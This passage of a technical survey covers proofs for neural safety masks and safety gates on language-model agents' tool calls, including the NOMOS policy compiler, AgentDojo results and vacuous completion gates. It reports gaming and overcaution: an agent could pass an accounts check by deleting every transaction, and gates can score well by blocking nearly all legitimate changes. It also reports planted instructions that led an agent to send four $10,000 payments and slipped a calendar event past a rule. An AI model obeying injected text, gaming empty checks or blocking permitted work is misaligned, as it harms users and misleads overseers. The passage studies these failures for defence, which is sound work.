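### What to prove again after a change

A proof applies to one particular network, machine and vehicle. The table shows what the developer has to repeat when one of them changes.

| Change | What needs a new proof |
|---|---|
| Retrained policy, same mask | nothing, unless a certificate uses the policy as its backup |
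| Retrained mask | choice and closure |
| Quantized mask | choice and closure, with a new rounding limit η |
| New library, chip or batch size | the rounding limit η, unless it already covers the new arithmetic |
| New sensor | the error bound e, and choice and closure if e has grown |
| Heavier load or different brakes | the environment model, the set K, and choice and closure |
| Bug found in the verifier | every proof without a certificate that an independent checker confirms |

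*Quantisation*, which stores a network's numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time, needs particular care because it changes the weights and makes rounding coarser. When Murray ran his ordinary networks at 16 bits, false certificates appeared for changes thousands of times larger than at 32 bits, and his corrected method could certify nothing. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers as scaled integers, as an alternative because it can keep the rounding error within a known bound. Sums of these integers don't depend on the order of addition unless they overflow.

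A software update can invalidate a proof about a mask even if it leaves the weights unchanged, because a proof that depends on a fixed order of operations no longer applies if the update changes that order. In the backdoor experiment, a different batch size alone changed nearly every answer, though an ordinary mask is unlikely to react so strongly.

Proofs for small masks are quick to repeat. The final proofs for Yang and colleagues' certificates took between half a second and about five minutes, so a developer can run such proofs automatically before every release. The release gate should treat a timeout or a missing result as a failure, for the reason Jeon's case showed. It should also compare the installed file with the one the verifier checked, because a proof covers only the network that was checked.

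## Gates on the tool calls of language-model agents

A language model becomes an agent when it can call tools, which are programs that issue a refund, cancel a booking or delete a file. The model proposes a call with its arguments, such as a reservation number, and a safety gate permits or refuses the call before it runs. A false allow permits a call that breaks the operator's policy, and a false block refuses a call that the policy permits. The agent's state is much harder to describe than the vehicle's because it includes a conversation in ordinary language, and the specification is usually a document written for human staff.

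A *learned gate* is a classifier or a second language model that judges each proposed call. A *compiled gate* applies fixed rules derived from the written policy.

### Why a learned gate is hard to prove

A proof needs a declared state set, and nobody knows how to write one down for text. For example, if a chatbot must admit to being a machine whenever a user asks, the set has to cover every way of asking, and no list or formula captures them all.

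The usual workaround is to turn sentences into numbers. An *embedding* model maps each sentence to a point, ideally with similar meanings close together, and a small network classifies the points. The safeNLP benchmark from the yearly verification competition has two such networks, one for questions about whether the user is talking to a machine and one for medical questions. Ladner and colleagues explain that each network has 30 inputs and 128 hidden units. For each verification query, the designers reworded a sentence in several ways, embedded all the versions and took the smallest box that contains them. The verifier has 20 seconds to prove that the network classifies every point in the box correctly. That claim is false for 662 of the 1,080 verification queries.

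Current tools easily handle networks of this size, but the results provide little information about sentences. Almost no point in a box is the embedding of a real sentence, so a counterexample may be a point that no user could produce. A proof covers only the points in the box, and other rewordings of the same question may lie outside it.

In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) measured how often that happens by generating new rewordings and counting how many fell inside any of their boxes. The table shows the results for networks without special training.

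| Boxes | Machine questions: boxes proved | Machine questions: rewordings inside | Medical: boxes proved | Medical: rewordings inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny cubes around each sentence | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Cubes ten times as wide | 0.00% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Boxes around rewordings | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |

The boxes that are easy to prove contain almost no new sentences. *ANTONIO* (2023), an earlier paper on such benchmarks, calls this kind of result "mathematically sound but pragmatically useless". Boxes built from rewordings contain more new sentences, and a complete verifier proved more of these boxes (11.69% and 61.57%). But the 47.67% includes rewordings in unproved boxes, so the share covered by a proof is probably much smaller. Training the network on the boxes, as was done for the competition's networks, makes more of them provable but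 doesn't make them contain the missing sentences.

A box can also contain sentences that differ in meaning. Casadio and colleagues give the example of a user who writes that they like to chat to a human and asks "are you one?". A language model reworded this as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks about the chatbot's identity. If both sentences are in the box, a proof that the network treats them alike also proves that it gets one of them wrong.

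Gating tool calls is harder than either classifier's task because the gate must evaluate the whole conversation as well as the proposed call. A gate that is itself a large language model is also far too big for current verifiers, so the evidence for it consists of measured error rates.

### Compiling a policy into rules

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, present a compiler that turns a policy document into a gate:

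1. A program splits the document into clauses.
2. A language model translates each clause into the form "block these tools when this condition holds". It must choose the condition from a fixed list that people have written and programmed in advance. The model does this five times, and a majority vote decides which rules to keep.
3. A program checks the candidate rules for structural faults, and repairs or rejects the faulty ones.
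4. The compiler writes out the remaining rules, each with the sentence it came from.

For example, the airline policy includes the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified". The resulting rule blocks the tool that changes flights if the reservation is in basic economy. The gate takes its facts only from tool results and the user's messages, so if an agent is tricked into claiming that the user approved a payment, the claim doesn't affect the gate's decision.

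The third step is what Yu and colleagues call static verification. The table shows the faults it found.

| Fault | Airline, 79 candidates | Retail, 53 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tool needed to satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| The rule demands confirmation for merely looking something up | 5 | 0 |
| The rule uses an argument that the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
| No available tool could ever satisfy the rule | 5 | 0 |
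| The rule covers all tools and can't be narrowed down | 11 | 2 |

One retail rule blocked every tool, including the two that identify customers, until the agent had identified the customer, so no conversation could have got past it. After repairs, voting and the removal of duplicates, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained. In a separate test without any checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work.

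These checks are useful, but they establish much less than the proofs in earlier sections. They cover each rule separately, so two rules can still block each other's tools. They also don't show that a rule means the same as its policy clause. For example, the basic economy rule blocks customers who want to keep their flights and upgrade the cabin, even though the policy allows this.

A stronger proof is possible for part of the gate. The airline gate's decisions depend on ten true-or-false conditions, so a program could check them against a specification for all 1,024 combinations. The proof would still depend on the correctness of the programs that evaluate each condition. Yu and colleagues publish the rules but not these programs, so outsiders can't check the programs.

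### What the rules leave out

A gate of this kind controls only tool calls, so it can't enforce rules about what the agent may say. The airline policy also requires the agent to list the details of a change before the customer agrees to it. The gate checks that the customer agreed, but not that the list was complete or correct.

Other requirements are only partly encoded. In a banking test, one rule requires that the user asked for the change, but the program that checks this rule accepts any payment to someone the user named or has dealt with before, even if the user didn't request it. Because of an instruction planted in its data, one agent sent four payments of $10,000 to a known payee. All four satisfied the rules, although the user had only asked a question.

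The compiler also misses clauses that code could check. It produced candidate rules from 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy. Two retail clauses it missed, on where refunds may go and on exchanging an item for itself, accounted for 21 of the 40 violations that remained with the gate in place.

### Results on airline and retail tasks

Yu and colleagues tested the gate on τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, with a 26-billion-parameter model as the agent. They ran 50 airline tasks five times each and 114 retail tasks four times each. They counted violations using a separate set of hand-written rules, which covered 16 airline clauses and 11 retail clauses.

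| Tasks | Gate | Data-changing calls that broke a rule | Runs completed | Runs completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | no | 66.3% (234 of 353) | 39.2% | 32.4% |
| Airline | yes | 2.6% (3 of 116) | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| Retail | no | 30.8% (188 of 611) | 52.4% | 41.0% |
| Retail | yes | 6.9% (40 of 582) | 50.2% | 47.8% |

The airline improvement is convincing. The retail improvement depends on how one interprets the policy's confirmation requirement. If every change needs its own "yes", the gate raises safe completion by 6.8 percentage points. If one "yes" can cover several announced changes, 47.1% of runs were safe without the gate, and the gate's gain of 0.7 points could easily be due to chance.

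A gate can also score well on safe completion by blocking nearly everything. With a second model, Llama-3.3-70B, the gate raised safe completion on the airline tasks from 18.4% to 46.8% (117 of 250 runs). But the agent made only 28 data-changing calls in all 250 runs, so at least 89 of the successful runs changed nothing. A gate that refused every change could have done as well in those runs. Like the mask that forbids every action, such a gate has no false allows. A benchmark can expose it only if enough of the tasks require a change.

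The harm from false blocks is clearest on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in the data an agent reads. On its workplace messaging tasks, the gate reduced successful attacks from 70.5% to zero, but the agent's success on ordinary tasks fell from 90.5% to 14.3%. The rules only allow messages to people and channels that the user named. An ordinary task may require the agent to look up a channel and post there, which the rules block just as they would an attack. On the banking tasks, where users more often name the recipient, success on ordinary tasks fell only from 79.2% to 70.8%.

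### Deciding which requirements code can check

Someone has to decide which clauses to turn into rules and which to leave to a judge. For example, a firm may have to disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can compare the dates, but deciding whether a conflict is material requires judgement.

Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, tested whether language models can tell conditions that code can settle from those that need judgement. Four models sorted 832 conditions from six sources. They agreed almost perfectly on clear cases but often disagreed on regulations. On the rules of a deployed credit agent, all four leaned towards trusting code too much, labelling between 29% and 71% of the conditions that need judgement as checkable by code. A newer reasoning model mislabelled 92% of them.

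This is the dangerous direction, because a system that trusts the label never sends the condition to a judge. Of the original four models, GPT-4o had the highest rate on the agent's rules (71%) but the lowest on regulations (1%), so a developer can't simply pick the most cautious model.

The percentages are rough. Only 24 of the agent's 73 conditions count as needing judgement, and only four do if we exclude rules that their writers marked for both kinds of checking. The finding is still a good reason not to let a model decide alone.

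Rhodes proposes testing the code instead of relying on the label. A check qualifies only if it uses facts that the agent can't write, responds when those facts change, and gives the same answer when the record is reworded. One of the credit agent's rules forbids setting the field "customer_consent_logged" to true without explicit consent. A program can read that field, but the agent fills it in, so the check would only confirm the agent's claim. Of the 20 conditions accepted using these tests, 17 were checkable by code. Accepting every condition on which the four models agreed gave 34 of 41, so the tests were only slightly more accurate and accepted about half as many conditions.

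NOMOS limits this problem by making the model choose from conditions that people have programmed, but the model can still choose one weaker than the clause. In a travel test, the policy allowed only calendar events whose title and participants the user had requested. The compiled rule checked only that the user had asked for some change, so it let a planted event through.

### Gates that pass when there is nothing to check

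A gate can also fail because the thing it should check is missing. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) call such a gate *vacuous*. They studied gates that decide whether an agent has finished a task and found 47 vacuous ones in their own released code, all of which had passed review.

One gate checked an agent's repairs to a set of accounts. It required that debits equal credits and that every transaction have a category. An agent could pass by deleting all the transactions, since both totals would then be zero and no transaction would lack a category. The instructions prohibited deletions, but the gate didn't enforce this.

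Another gate was meant to catch invented legal citations. It searched the document for citations to the law reports on a reference list, then checked each one it found. The search missed an invented citation to a report that wasn't on the list, so the gate had no citations to check and passed the document.

Both gates pass if P(x) is true for every x in a set S, which is automatically the case when S is empty. Their checks ran correctly, but on an empty set, whereas Jeon's release gate passed because its checks had never run. A refund gate would have the same fault as these two if it required every listed item to have been returned but accepted an empty list. Requiring S to be non-empty fixes the simplest cases. For the accounts, Bhardwaj and colleagues required all the original transactions to be present, which also catches an agent that deletes only some of them.

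An earlier version of NOMOS had a related fault in its messaging rules. It applied a rule about unknown recipients to tools that have no "recipient" argument, so the rule found no unknown recipient and never blocked anything, and 15 of 105 attacks succeeded. Comparing the rule's arguments with those of each tool revealed the fault without running the agent.

After repairing their gates, Bhardwaj and colleagues tested them on 209 deliberately damaged results, and the gates accepted none. They then damaged results in new ways, and the gates accepted 23.3% of these.

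### Combining rules with a learned gate

Compiled rules are the better choice for any clause that code can check using facts the agent can't alter. People can read them, they give the same answer every time, and a persuasive message doesn't affect them unless it changes those facts. They are also fast, taking about three microseconds per decision in Yu and colleagues' gate. Yu and colleagues compared this gate with a language model that read the whole conversation before each data-changing call. Task success didn't differ significantly, but runs with the language model took 74% longer. With a smaller model as the judge, the agent completed 16% of airline tasks in all five attempts, compared with 32% with the rules. The comparison didn't include violation rates, so it doesn't show which gate was safer.

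The main argument for a learned gate is that it can apply clauses nobody has encoded and reveal faults in the rules. Yu and colleagues asked a language model to review 160 calls that their hand-written checker had classified. They examined the 77 disagreements about the encoded clauses and found that 30 were factual errors by the model, including a claim that a booking made 23 hours earlier had missed a 24-hour deadline. But three were real violations that the checker had missed. Adding rules for these violations raised the measured retail violation rate with the gate from 3.3% to 6.9%.

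The safest way to combine the rules with the learned gate is to permit a call only if both permit it. A false allow then requires both to be wrong about the same call. If the rules wrongly permit 5% of forbidden calls and the learned gate 10%, the combination permits at most 5%. Multiplying the two rates would be right only if the gates fail independently, as with several masks that vote. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that adding a model this way never increases false allows, however bad the model is. Any proof about the rules still holds, because the learned gate can only refuse more calls.

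Using both gates blocks more legitimate calls, since either gate can refuse one. The guarantee would be lost if an operator let the learned gate overrule the rules, for example to recover some of the lost messaging tasks, because an attacker would then only have to get a call past the learned gate. It would be safer to ask the user to approve the recipient, as long as the approval reaches the gate directly and not through the agent.
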